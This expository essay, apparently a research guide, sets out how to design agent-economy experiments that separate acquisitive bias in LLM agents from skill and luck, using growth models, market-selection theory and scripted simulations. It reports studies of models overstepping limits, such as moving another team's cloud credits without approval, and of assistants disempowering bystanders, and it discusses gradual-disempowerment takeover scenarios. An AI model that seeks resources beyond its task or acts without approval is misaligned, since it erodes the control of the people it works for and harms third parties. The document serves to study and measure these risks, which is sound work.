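# Designing agent-economy experiments that separate acquisitive bias from skill and luck

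## What the experiment has to show

An agent economy is a simulated or real market in which AI agents earn, spend, trade or hold resources over many rounds. The agents are usually large language models, the systems behind chatbots, with tools that let them place orders, set prices or pay wages. Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, put 100 agents in charge of a simulated town mapped on a real lakeside district in Pokhara, Nepal. The agents worked shifts, ran businesses and bought food for up to 26 simulated weeks. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect a very large agent economy to develop by accident as people and firms hand more of their dealings to agents. In one of their examples, two personal assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date, and one pays the other to give way.

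Some agents in these economies finish with far more than others. They may have been better at business or luckier, or they may have had a slight bias towards acquiring things whatever their task was. The last possibility is more worrying because, if many AI agents share that bias, together they might come to control resources that people would otherwise control, even if no single agent did anything alarming.

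### Where the claim comes from

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes the setting, in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, "without any coordinated power-seeking" by AI. Its economic argument starts from the premise that people matter to markets because they work and spend. Labour income is about 60% of US GDP, and consumer spending is around 70% of GDP. If AI does the work, that income stops flowing to workers. In the milder version, people stay prosperous in absolute terms, while AI systems control a growing share of all resources and make a growing share of the decisions.

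Kulveit and colleagues hold that the drift can happen without a greedy agent, even while every AI system does exactly what its instructions ask, because firms have their own reasons to replace people. The acquisitive part of the claim comes from Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019), which argued that patterns that seek to expand their own influence tend to gain it (his examples include corrupt bureaucrats and companies obsessed with growth), and so can come to dominate large systems unless competition or a deliberate effort holds them back. Combining the two gives the claim under test, that an acquisitive bias too small for any owner to notice changes the total when a very large number of agents share it. The position paper *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (2026) makes the same argument about flattery, where a 1% bias per conversation becomes a measurable loss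 of accurate information across a population.

Kulveit and colleagues therefore supply both the setting and a rival explanation. The AI side's holdings could grow a great deal without any acquisitive bias.

### Reasons to doubt it

The theoretical case for expecting such a bias rests on instrumental convergence, the idea that resources and power help with almost any goal, so agents with almost any goal will pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims. The first is that money would help an agent reach its goals. The second is that the agent will actually pursue money, which is a separate claim because agents have several goals at once. The third, which is far stronger, is that the agent will pursue money to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. As an example, Thorstad notes that he would not rob a bank even though money would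 be useful to him.

The best-known formal support is a set of theorems in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. They define the power of a situation *s* as, roughly, how well an ideal agent could do from there, averaged over the goals it might have:

Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)]

V\* is the best total reward the agent can reach from *s*, R is the reward for being there, γ is the weight on the future, and E is the average over possible reward functions. The theorems establish that situations with more options have more power under most ways of shuffling the rewards among outcomes, and that moves which keep options open tend to be optimal. Being shut down leaves the agent one option, so avoiding it tends to be optimal. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents also tend to pile up resources at other agents' expense.

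Thorstad doubts that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values predicts anything about a trained agent. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Those values can be swapped on paper, but that doesn't show that he could easily have ended up with the swapped ones. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, a "Dreamland" in which the agent counts sheep. By the same counting, most agents should enter Dreamland and stay. His earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), adds that the theorems leave out the choices of the people who design the agents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but thinks it predicts behaviour well mainly where an agent has a real chance of near-absolute power,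 which an agent running a shop with a few hundred dollars does not have.

This criticism applies indirectly to the summing claim. Thorstad grants that AI agents will be slightly misaligned, and would count a system that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, but he disputes the step from there to catastrophe. Under the summing claim, catastrophe would come from the number of agents rather than the strength of their motives, so supporting it requires evidence that the small leaning exists and that small leanings add up across agents.

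On existence, the behaviour measured so far is rare and varies greatly between models. In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven office-style jobs, each with an official route and a tempting shortcut, such as moving cloud credits out of another team's budget without approval. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Most of the models took it at least occasionally, but two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. The models mostly took the shortcut to finish the job, since blocking the official route raised the count from 4 runs in 210 to 37. Taking a shortcut for that reason does not by itself show a leaning to acquire. Where the rules permitted the shortcut but it did not help with the task, the reported differences imply that models took it in about one run in 210.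 That condition comes closest to testing for acquisitiveness for its own sake, though only some of the seven jobs involve resources. The jobs were also short, and a year of trading may bring out more of this behaviour.

Leanings might also point in different directions and cancel, depending on how much the agents have in common. Suppose each agent's excess takings consist of a shared part and an independent private part that varies at random around zero. Across 100 agents, a shared part of 1 adds up to 100. Private parts with a typical size of 5 add up to only about 50 in either direction, because they partly cancel and their total grows only with the square root of the number of agents. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) reports a very large shared part when teams of up to 30 copies of one small model made rough numerical estimates.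 Errors common to all the copies made up about 87% of the squared error, and averaging the team's answers removed only about 6%. A team of five different models did beat its members. Guessing quantities is very different from hoarding money, so this is an analogy, but it suggests that leanings are least likely to cancel in an economy that runs on copies of one model.

Competition is a harder obstacle. A seller that holds out for slightly too much loses the customer to a seller that does not. Two buyers that both want slightly too much stock bid up its price, and the supplier gains the difference. Even where the bias is profitable, multiplying one agent's gain by the number of agents overstates what the group gains. Suppose fifty AI accounts and fifty human accounts hold 1 each, and a single biased agent takes 0.16 from other AI agents and 0.04 from people, for a total of 0.2. If all fifty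 AI agents are biased and each still takes the same amounts, the AI side gains 50 × 0.04 = 2, because what AI agents take from each other stays on the AI side. Its share rises from 50% to 52%. Multiplying the full 0.2 by fifty would instead give a gain of 10 and a share of 60%. Competition between firms may have the opposite effect, since Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to lose ground to companies that delegate.

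An agent that runs a shop normally runs it for an owner, and if the owner withdraws all the money every month, the agent's acquisitive bias makes a human richer. Christiano's influence-seeking systems start out earning money for "them and their owners". This could change. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that effectively own themselves, and list limits on AI ownership of assets among the possible remedies. *The Agent Economy* (2026) instead proposes agents that have their own wallets and identities, are independent of any human operator, and can own assets. The experimenter therefore has to choose and state a rule for withdrawals.

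### Bias, skill and luck

Acquisitive bias is a tendency to gather or keep more resources than the assigned task requires. Skill is how much an agent can earn from given resources when told to earn as much as it can. Luck covers differences in outcome that come from chance: random events, starting position, the order of moves, and randomness in the model's output.

Suppose three agents each run a vending machine for a year, a popular set-up since the benchmark Vending-Bench. Their owners give them identical instructions: keep the machine stocked, sell at the listed prices, refund customers when it jams, and bank the remaining money. Each of the three banks $5,000, while a typical agent banks $3,000.

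- Agent A found a cheaper wholesaler and dropped the snacks that nobody bought.
- Agent B managed its machine in a perfectly ordinary way until roadworks sent a stream of commuters past it.
- Agent C had an ordinary site and ordinary suppliers, but charged a little over the list and left refund requests unanswered.

Because the three agents have the same bank balance, distinguishing them requires other measurements. An experimenter can measure skill by giving all three the same machine on the same street, instructing them to earn as much as possible by permitted means, and averaging the results over many runs. Agent A earns the most. Luck can be measured by replaying the original year with new random events and looking at the spread of results. Without the roadworks, Agent B falls back to about $3,000. Bias can be measured by comparing what each agent took with what its instructions entitled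 it to. Agent C's bias is $2,000, the total of its overcharging and unpaid refunds.

The test needs a task with a limit, such as a price list, a budget or an amount that counts as enough. If the owner asks for as much money as possible by any means, no sum is more than the task calls for, so a bias can't be detected.

Unspent money is also weak evidence of acquisitive bias. Regmi and colleagues gave 5,000 rupees each to 20 randomly chosen agents in their town. Thirteen simulated days later, the agents still held 96.7% of it, whereas human households typically spend 20–50% of a windfall. But the same agents hardly used other options either. In a typical run they changed a price about 18 times in some 28,000 actions, so inertia explains the unspent money at least as well as greed does.

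### Concentration and collective share

Two different quantities tend to go by the name of "inequality" in this area. Concentration is how unevenly resources are spread among individual accounts. Its usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (all equal) to nearly 1 (one account holds everything). For *n* accounts with holdings *x* and mean holding *m*:

G = (sum of |*xᵢ* − *xⱼ*| over all pairs *i*, *j*) / (2*n*²*m*)

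The Gini coefficient is the average gap between two accounts drawn at random, divided by twice the mean. The top share is the fraction of all resources that the richest account, or the richest tenth of accounts, holds. It is cruder than the Gini coefficient but easier to read. The collective share is the fraction of all resources that one class of agents, such as all AI agents, holds together.

The two quantities can part company completely, as a pair of invented economies shows.

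| | Economy 1 | Economy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Fifty AI accounts | 3 each | one holds 50, the other 49 hold nothing |
| Fifty human accounts | 1 each | 1 each |
| Gini coefficient | 0.25 | about 0.74 |
| Share of the richest account | 1.5% | 50% |
| Collective share of the AI agents | 75% | 50% |

In Economy 1, half of all random pairs match a 3 with a 1, so the average gap is 1, the mean holding is 2, and the Gini is 0.25. That is fairly low inequality, yet AI agents hold three quarters of the total. Economy 2 has a tycoon and a very high Gini, but humans and AI agents hold equal totals. If the labels in Economy 1 were swapped so that the humans held 3 each, the AI share would drop to 25% and the Gini would stay at 0.25, because the formula doesn't depend on who owns what. A change in the Gini, or the lack of one, is therefore not evidence about collective AI power. Kulveit and colleagues propose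 tracking AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital, which is close to measuring the collective share, though it covers yearly output rather than accumulated holdings.

### Why somebody else has to be in the market

If every account belongs to a biased AI agent, the agents' collective share stays at 100% however greedy they are. That share can change only if the experiment includes an outside party that can gain or lose.

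Many agent economies have no human group to compare with the AI agents. In the Pokhara town, all 100 residents are AI agents, and the only outside accounts are a fund that adds tourists' money and a government account that takes money out. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.674 to 0.643 in the longest run, but this measures concentration among AI agents, not whether they gain relative to people. *AI Agent Economics* (2026) has the same limitation because each of its 24 separate worlds is made up of six GPT or DeepSeek agents.

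Tomašev and colleagues call the degree to which an agent market and the human economy affect each other its permeability. They treat it as the central design choice because exploitation that would stay inside a sealed market becomes real economic harm in a permeable one. Harm to outsiders is easy to overlook. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) placed a bystander in small simulated worlds where an assistant was helping someone else. The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27–96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, without needing any ill intent. A study that tracked only the assistant and its user would have missed this. Scripted agents, which follow a fixed rule and use no language model, can stand in for living people as the outside party, provided that they trade in the same market and their accounts are on the same books. An owner who withdraws profits belongs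 on the outside party's side of those books.

### The quantity to estimate

Write *S* for the AI agents' collective share at the end of a run, that is, their holdings divided by everyone's. The experiment has to estimate

Δ = E[*S* with the bias] − E[*S* without the bias]

where E is the average over many runs, and the two groups of runs match in everything else: the agents' measured skill, the starting holdings, the rules and the random events.

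The subtraction matters because the AI share may well change without any bias. Tomašev and colleagues cite early evidence that more capable AI assistants negotiate better deals for their users, which is a skill effect. Suppose AI agents start with 50% of the resources, finish with 58% when they have no bias, and finish with 61% when they have one. The biased runs alone would show a gain of 11 points, but the bias caused only 3 of them. Δ can also be zero while the Gini rises, if biased agents take only from one another. It can be negative if they demand so much that customers go elsewhere.

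## What compounding predicts for bias, skill and luck

An agent that keeps one per cent more than it should each round will not look unusual in any single round. But if it reinvests the extra money, the effect compounds. A simple growth model shows how large the effect can become and how long an experiment must run to distinguish it from chance.

### A minimal growth model

Let *w*(*t*) be an agent's wealth at the start of round *t*. The model has one line:

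log *w*(*t* + 1) = log *w*(*t*) + *b* + *r* + *s* × ε

The logarithm is natural, so a rise of 0.01 means growth of about 1%. The retention term *b* is zero if the agent pays out none of its wealth and becomes more negative the more it pays out. Acquisitive bias is the amount by which *b* exceeds the level the task requires. The return term *r* is what the agent earns on its capital, and represents skill. Luck enters through ε, a random number drawn each round with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and *s* sets the size of these shocks.

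Bias and skill affect an agent's balance in the same way. Suppose one agent earns 5% a round and hands 3% of the resulting balance to its owner. Its wealth grows by a factor of 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185 each round. Another agent earns only 4% but hands over 2.07%, so its wealth grows by a factor of 1.04 × 0.9793, which is also 1.0185. Apart from luck, the two balances follow the same path. Because bias and skill affect the path only through their sum, *b* + *r*, balances alone can't separate them, however long the record.

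A ledger that lists payouts separately from trading profits would settle this case, but it would not expose an agent that overcharges its customers, because overcharging looks like a high return. To separate the two terms reliably, the experimenter has to change the bias while holding skill fixed.

### How long a run has to last

Take two agents with equal starting wealth whose growth differs by *d* per round. After *T* rounds, the expected gap between their log wealths is *dT*. Each agent has also collected *T* independent shocks with a total variance of *s*²*T*. The gap contains both agents' shocks, so its standard deviation is *s*√(2*T*). The gap grows in proportion to time and the noise only with the square root of time, which means the gap wins eventually. The two are equal when

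*T* = 2*s*²/*d*²

With *d* = 0.01 and *s* = 0.1 (a 1% advantage, and shocks that typically move wealth by about 10%), the expected gap reaches one standard deviation at 200 rounds. By then the favoured agent is ahead in 84% of such pairs, compared with 76% after 100 rounds. The expected gap reaches 1.96 standard deviations, the usual threshold for statistical significance, at about 768 rounds. Even then, half of all pairs would fall short of the threshold, because observed gaps scatter around the expected gap.

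These horizons are long by the standards of existing agent economies. The longest run of the Pokhara town lasted 182 simulated days. With daily shocks of this size, the accumulated effect of a 1% daily advantage in a single agent would still have been smaller than the noise at the end of that run. An advantage half as large takes four times as long to exceed the noise.

With *n* independent agents in each class, the noise in the difference between the class averages shrinks by a factor of √*n*, and the horizon falls from 768 rounds to 768/*n*, or about 77 rounds for ten agents per class and 15 for fifty. Repeating the run with fresh shocks has the same effect, so the number of runs matters as much as their length.

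The word "independent" carries a lot of weight here. A shock that hits every account equally, such as a general rise in prices, drops out when the experimenter subtracts one class from the other. But a shock that strikes all the members of one class and spares the other does not average out, however many members there are. Fifty copies of one model may all overstock umbrellas in the same week. If a fraction *c* of each agent's shock variance is common to its class, the horizon becomes

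768 × (*c* + (1 − *c*)/*n*)

With *c* = 0.1, fifty agents per class need 91 rounds instead of 15, and adding more agents can't reduce that below 77. Copies of one model shared 87% of their errors in Fortuna and Bertalanič's estimation task. If they shared as much of their trading shocks, fifty agents per class would need about 670 rounds, almost as many as a single pair.

### The collective share

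The collective share *S* is easiest to follow through its odds, *S*/(1 − *S*), which are AI wealth divided by everyone else's. If every AI agent grows faster than the outside accounts by *d* per round, the odds multiply by *e* to the power *dT* over *T* rounds:

*S*(*T*)/(1 − *S*(*T*)) = *e*^(*dT*) × *S*(0)/(1 − *S*(0))

With *d* = 0.01, a class that starts at 50% holds 73% after 100 rounds and 95% after 300. A class that starts at 1% holds 17% after 300 rounds and reaches half after about 460. The share *S* rises by roughly *dS*(1 − *S*) per round, so it grows fastest at 50% and slowly near 0% and 100%. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory. The economist Norman derives it for traders' shares of consumption when, among other conditions, each trader has logarithmic utility.

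The Gini coefficient would be a poor measure of this shift, because luck alone produces very unequal fortunes. *On the origins of extreme wealth inequality in the Talent vs Luck Model* (Challet, Pluchino and colleagues, 2019) simulates people who may double their capital whenever they meet a lucky event. Even when everyone has maximum talent, capital ends up lognormally distributed, with many small fortunes and a few enormous ones. Luck also produces inequality in the growth model. If all agents have the same *b* and *r* and shocks of size 0.1, the Gini coefficient climbs from 0 to 0.52 in 100 rounds and to 0.78 in 300. Giving half the agents an advantage of 0.01 raises the 100-round figure only from 0.52 to 0.57, while their collective share goes from 50% to 73%.

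Those shares are for large classes. In a class of fifty accounts, a few lucky ones make up much of the total after 300 rounds, and the total typically differs from its expected value by about 60%. The share in a single run could therefore end far from 95%.

Redistribution changes the outcome more than anything else in the model. Suppose every account pays a fraction τ of its wealth into a pool each round, and all accounts receive equal parts of the pool. If half the accounts belong to AI agents, their share gains *dS*(1 − *S*) per round from the advantage and loses τ(*S* − ½) through the pool. It settles where the two are equal:

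*dS*(1 − *S*) = τ(*S* − ½)

For *d* = 0.01 and τ = 0.02 this reduces to *S*² + *S* − 1 = 0, which gives 62%.

| Wealth pooled each round | AI share at the start | After 100 rounds | After 300 rounds | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 73% | 95% | approaches 100% |
| 0.5% | 50% | 68% | 79% | 81% |
| 2% | 50% | 60% | 62% | 62% |

The final share depends only on the ratio of τ to *d*, so a modest levy can limit the effect of a small bias indefinitely. With a weak levy, the share takes a long time to settle. At 0.5%, it is still 13 points below its final value after 100 rounds, so a short experiment would understate that value.

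*Far from equilibrium* (Berman, Peters and Adamou, 2016) applies the same pooling rule to American wealth between 1917 and 2012. In its model everyone has the same expected growth rate, so only luck and redistribution shape the distribution of wealth. Without pooling, inequality grows until one person holds practically everything, whereas pooling eventually stabilises the distribution. *Ergodicity breaking in wealth dynamics* (2021) finds that a higher pooling rate or smaller shocks would make this stable distribution more equal. But the rate that best fitted the American data peaked at about 2% a year, and at that rate the distribution needed about 50 years to settle. From the mid-1980s the fitted rate was negative, meaning that wealth flowed on balance from poorer to richer people, as it does when owners collect rents. An agent economy in which a few accounts own the marketplace and charge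 the others for using it might also have a negative τ.

Withdrawals by owners have a different effect from pooling because they move money from AI accounts to human ones. If owners take a fraction *c* of AI wealth every round and the agents cannot resist, the AI share settles at 1 − *c*/*d*, where *d* is the AI agents' advantage before withdrawals. With *d* = 0.01, a withdrawal of 0.5% a round holds the share at 50%, and a withdrawal of 1% or more drives it towards zero.

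### Market selection theory

Economists have long studied a version of this calculation through the market selection hypothesis, which holds that markets move wealth towards traders who decide well, until the others no longer matter. Much of its mathematics goes back to *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956), which considers a gambler with inside information on a long series of even-money bets. Staking everything each time gives the highest expected capital, but the gambler will eventually lose a bet and be ruined. Kelly's gambler instead maximises the expected logarithm of capital, because logarithms add up over repeated bets. If each bet has a probability *q* of winning, the best stake is a fraction 2*q* − 1 of current capital. For *q* = 0.6 that is 20%, and capital grows by about 2% per bet. At a stake of 40% it shrinks slightly. An agent whose acquisitiveness leads it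 to stake more can therefore end up poorer, because its return term falls.

In Kelly's problem, the bettor takes the odds as given. Blume and Easley extended the argument in 1992 to a market in which the traders' own investments set the prices. Their later survey, *Market Competition and Selection* (2007), reports that a trader who saves the largest fraction of wealth and divides those savings according to the true probabilities eventually owns everything. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, let traders choose how much to save. Among traders who discount the future equally, those who are accurate at predicting prosper, while the inaccurate ones disappear from the market.

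Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, combine patience and accuracy in a survival index:

survival index = log β − *I*, where *I* = sum over outcomes of *p* × log(*p*/*p*′)

The discount factor β is the weight a trader gives to the next round relative to this one. For a trader with logarithmic utility, it is also the fraction of wealth reinvested each round. *I* measures how far the trader's believed probabilities *p*′ are from the true probabilities *p*, and is zero when they match. Any trader whose index is lower than another trader's vanishes in the long run.

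The index has the same form as *b* + *r*, with patience in place of retention and accuracy in place of returns. Suppose two traders bet repeatedly on a fair coin. Ann knows it is fair and reinvests 95% of her wealth each round. Bob thinks heads has a 60% chance and reinvests 98%. Bob's mistake lowers his growth rate by 0.020 per round, but his extra saving raises it by log(0.98/0.95) = 0.031, so his wealth grows about 0.011 per round faster than Ann's and he eventually owns nearly everything. An observer who took wealth as proof of skill would conclude that Bob was the better forecaster.

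Small differences in forecasting accuracy also have little effect. For a near-even bet, an error of ε in the probability lowers growth by about 2ε² per round, according to bounds used in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos, 2025). An error of one percentage point thus lowers growth by 0.0002 per round, whereas retaining one per cent more raises it by 0.01, fifty times as much. Easley and colleagues calculate that even against a perfectly accurate rival, a trader with an error of ε can keep a large part of the market for on the order of 1/ε² rounds. Using calibrated numbers, *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008) likewise describes selection against mistaken investors as "excessively slow", and finds that even slight differences in preferences can allow a badly mistaken investor to dominate. Large differences in information act much faster, as Qian (2026)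 found in a betting market among language-model agents in *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents*.

These theorems need strong assumptions. Markets must be complete, meaning traders can buy or sell a claim on every possible outcome. The economy's total resources must stay within fixed bounds, or at least not grow too fast. Each trader must treat prices as given, and the set of traders must stay the same. A simulated town fails the first condition if its agents can buy food and hire staff but cannot insure against a bad tourist season.

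Selection may not favor accurate traders when its assumptions fail. Blume and Easley describe an incomplete market in which over-optimistic traders bid up the price of an asset. The well-informed traders sensibly respond by spending more and saving less, so they eventually vanish from the market. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies, Quasi Non-Ergodicity and Wealth Inequality* (2020) finds that accuracy also brings no lasting advantage when new traders keep arriving and the process they are predicting is very hard to learn.

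*Market Selection and Asset Pricing* (Blume and Easley, 2008) describes a result by Dutta and Radner that bears more directly on acquisitive bias. It concerns firms that maximise the expected value of the dividends they pay. Such a firm keeps no more than a certain reserve and pays out the rest, because its owners are better off with the money. Eventually a run of losses exceeds the reserve and the firm goes bankrupt. Other policies give a firm some chance of surviving indefinitely, so after a long time nearly all the survivors may be firms that did not serve their owners best.

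The same filter could operate in an agent economy that removes bankrupt agents. Agents that pay their owners promptly would fail more often, so the survivors would look acquisitive on average even if no agent had changed its behaviour. An experimenter can avoid this error by counting every agent that started, including those that went bankrupt.

### When the model's assumptions fail

The growth model's assumptions make it easy for a small bias to become a large one. Every agent can reinvest at the same rate of return however rich it becomes, resources never run out, and biased agents have no reason to interfere with one another.

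A ceiling on the economy's total wealth does not by itself stop the AI share from rising. Blume and Easley assume such a ceiling, and in their model one trader can still end up with everything. The rise slows when extra wealth stops earning extra income. Kelly mentions a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, so nothing compounds. Similarly, a vending machine on a street with a fixed number of passers-by can earn little more by reinvesting its profits.

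Suppose each account earns $100 a round whatever its balance, and pays out 5% of the balance. The balance settles at $2,000, where payouts match income. An AI agent that pays out 4% settles at $2,500. If half the accounts belong to AI agents, their share of total wealth levels off at 56%. In the compounding model, the same one-point difference in retention gives them about 95% after 300 rounds, and their share keeps rising. An experimenter should therefore find out how an agent's income depends on its wealth before extrapolating from a short run.

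Depletion can make a bias profitable for those who have it while reducing the economy's total output. Suppose ten boats fish a stock that can reach 1,000 tonnes and regrows each round by 0.4 × stock × (1 − stock/1,000). If every boat catches 2% of the stock per round, the stock settles at 500 tonnes and the fleet lands 100 tonnes a round, the most the fishery can sustain. If AI agents run five of the boats and catch 3% each, the stock settles at 375 tonnes. The AI boats then land 56 tonnes a round instead of 50, and the other five land 38 instead of 50. The AI boats' share of the catch rises from 50% to 60%, while the total catch falls by 6%.

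If all ten boats take 3%, the stock drops to 250 tonnes and each group of five lands only 38 tonnes, so every boat does worse than when all of them showed restraint. At 4% each, the stock dies out. An economy with only biased agents could therefore make the bias look self-defeating, even though the same bias increases a boat's catch when the other half of the fleet shows restraint. The experimenter needs to record both the share and the total, because the share alone would hide the shrinking total.

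Biased agents hinder one another in some markets but not in others. If their bias is to pay their owners too little, they do not hinder one another, and *d* stays the same however many there are. If they take money from whoever they trade with, only trades with outsiders add to the AI share, and these trades become rarer as that share grows. The factor (1 − *S*) in the growth equation already accounts for this decline.

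The equation fails when biased agents harm each other, for example by starting a price war or bidding up the cost of stock. Suppose this reduces their advantage from *d* to *d* − *kS*, where *k* measures the damage. The AI share *S* then stops rising at *d*/*k*. With *d* = 0.01, this limit is 80% for *k* = 0.0125 and 50% for *k* = 0.02. In the second case, AI agents that began with half the resources would gain nothing.

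Blume and Easley report that when firms' profits depend on who holds the capital, the process may never settle, and inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. An experimenter can test for rivalry among biased agents by varying their number in otherwise identical economies. If the advantage per agent falls as their number rises, a test with a single biased agent will overstate what each would gain in a population of them.

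## Scripted simulations in which no agent is greedy

Researchers simulated economies with scripted agents long before language models could trade. In the simulations below, every agent follows the same rule, so none is greedier than the others. Any concentration of wealth comes from the rules of the economy, differences in ability, or chance. Wealth usually still becomes highly concentrated, so an experiment on acquisitive bias has to show an effect beyond this baseline.

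### Sugarscape

Joshua Epstein and Robert Axtell introduced Sugarscape in their 1996 book *Growing Artificial Societies*. Its agents live on a grid and gather sugar, which is both their food and their wealth. The grid has two peaks, where each cell can hold 4 units of sugar, surrounded by rings of cells that hold 3, 2 and 1. The version in Runestone Academy's *Sugarscape*, an online textbook chapter, starts with 400 agents in random places. Each agent has a random stock of 5 to 25 units, a metabolism of 1 to 4 (the sugar it burns per round) and a vision of 1 to 6 (how many cells it can see in each of the four compass directions). In every round the agents act one at a time, in random order:

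1. The agent looks as far as its vision allows and picks the unoccupied cell with the most sugar, or the nearest such cell if several tie.
2. It moves there and takes all the sugar.
3. It burns sugar according to its metabolism. If its stock falls below zero, it starves and leaves the grid.

Once all the agents have acted, each cell grows back 1 unit, up to its capacity.

If two agents both start with 15 units of sugar and gather 2 per round, one that burns 1 per round owns 75 after 60 rounds, while one that burns 3 starves in round 16. Vision and position affect how much an agent gathers. An agent that sees six cells ahead soon reaches a peak, while a short-sighted one wanders around a plateau where every cell in view looks the same. An agent that starts far from the peaks may starve before it gets there. The population falls to about 250, and the survivors, who tend to have good vision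 or a low metabolism, can keep accumulating sugar indefinitely.

Stored sugar earns no return, so wealth grows linearly instead of compounding as it does in the growth model. The inequality comes from lasting differences in how much sugar each agent has left over per round. In Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality*, agents live for 60 to 100 rounds, and a random newcomer replaces each one that dies. The wealth distribution settles after about 200 rounds, with a median of about 20 units and a maximum above 150. *Agent-Based Models in Social Physics* (Quang, Jung and colleagues, 2018) reports that inequality persists when the modeller changes the metabolic rates or the starting stocks.

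Vision is a kind of skill, while starting position, starting stock and the order of moves are luck. Metabolism, the rate at which an agent uses up its stock, is harder to classify. The agent can't choose it, but an agent with a low metabolism keeps more of what it gathers, and its balance looks the same as that of an agent that pays its owner too little.

These agents may still be greedy. *Replacing Sugarscape* (Kremer-Herman and Gupta, 2023), a reimplementation of the model, calls them "inherently greedy", and an agent does take all the sugar in its cell even when it already owns more than it will ever burn. Because the agents share this appetite, it can't explain why one ends up richer than another, but it can raise inequality overall. *Simulation of Emergence in Artificial Societies* (Foguelman, Ferreyra and colleagues, 2021) changed only the appetite, so that agents took just what they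 were about to burn whenever the Gini coefficient was above a threshold.

Under the classic rule, the Gini rose from about 0.22 to 0.42. Random starting stocks between 5 and 25 produce the initial value by themselves, since (25 − 5)/(3 × (25 + 5)) = 0.22. With the threshold at 0.2, which the economy exceeded from the start, the Gini ended at 0.27, so restraint removed about three quarters of the rise. Because every agent's behavior changed drastically at once, this result doesn't show what a slight bias in some agents would do.

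### Talent versus luck

*Talent vs Luck* (Pluchino, Biondo and Rapisarda, 2018) simulates 1,000 agents over a 40-year working life, in six-month steps. Talent follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so about two thirds of the agents lie between 0.5 and 0.7. Each agent stays in one place and starts with 10 units of capital, while 500 events, half lucky and half unlucky, drift around them. When a lucky event reaches an agent, the agent's capital doubles with a probability equal to the agent's talent. An unlucky event always halves the agent's capital.

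In a typical run, the 20 richest agents finished with 44% of all capital and the richest fifth with 80%, while almost half the population ended with less than the 10 units they started with. The richest agent had 2,560 units and a talent of 0.61, barely above average. The most talented agent, with a talent of 0.89, finished with 0.625 units.

Agents with a talent above 0.8 came first in only 3% of 100 runs, and Pluchino and colleagues conclude that luck matters more than talent for reaching the top. But only about 2% of the population is that talented, so the low figure largely reflects how few of them there are. Across 10,000 runs, the winners' talents followed a bell curve with a mean of 0.667 and a standard deviation of 0.09. Dividing that curve by the population's curve gives each agent's relative chance of winning, and an agent with a talent of 0.8 is about three times as likely to finish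 first as an agent with 0.6. The most talented agent in each run also finished with more, about 63 units on average, compared with 33 for agents of ordinary talent. In this model, averaging over many runs makes the effect of skill fairly easy to see, though it is hard to see in the ranking from a single run.

Challet and colleagues removed the unlucky events and traced the inequality to repeated doubling. Without those events, an agent's final capital is its starting capital times 2^*k*, where *k* is the number of lucky events it exploited. In a run with 10,000 agents and 30 steps, most agents met between 2 and 10 lucky events, and none met more than 18. This spread is modest, but an agent that exploits 2 events multiplies its capital by 4, while one that exploits 10 multiplies it by 1,024. Slight differences in talent widen the gap further.

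These agents never trade or compete, so even when the top share is very high, the richest agents have taken nothing from the others.

Luck on this scale also shifts a group's collective share of capital. Suppose an experimenter labels a random half of Pluchino's agents "AI". Because 20 agents hold 44% of the capital, the "AI" share in a single run will typically miss 50% by about 5 points or more, even though the labels have no effect. One such run could not distinguish a real bias effect of 3 points from luck.

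### Identical agents who trade at random

Random-exchange models remove even the differences in talent. Banzhaf (2020), in *The Effects of Taxes on Wealth Inequality in Artificial Chemistry Models*, gave 1,000 identical agents the same amount of money. At each step two random agents meet and chance decides which of them pays the other. Banzhaf compared two rules for the size of the payment:

- If the payment is a percentage of the pair's average wealth, the Gini coefficient climbs to about 0.5 and fluctuates there.
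- If it is a percentage of the poorer agent's wealth, the Gini approaches 1. In the final state one agent owns everything, although a simulation of reasonable length never gets that far.

Researchers call the rule based on the poorer agent's wealth the yard-sale model. *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* (2023) points out that the expected gain from every exchange is zero, so neither side has a reason to refuse. But gains and losses multiply, so a poor agent that wins and loses equally often against much richer partners still gets poorer. If the payment is 20% of the poorer agent's wealth, one win and one loss leave it with 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of what it had, while its partners' wealth changes by a much smaller fraction. As the agent gets poorer, its stakes shrink, which makes its losses harder to recover. *An H theorem for Boltzmann's equation for the Yard-Sale Model* (Boghosian,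 Johnson and Marcq, 2014) proved that without redistribution this process ends with one individual holding all the wealth.

The rule based on average wealth lets poor agents recover. If an agent with 20 units meets one with 180, a payment of 20% of their average wealth is 20 units, so the poor agent can double its money or lose it all in a single deal. Under the yard-sale rule, only 4 units would change hands.

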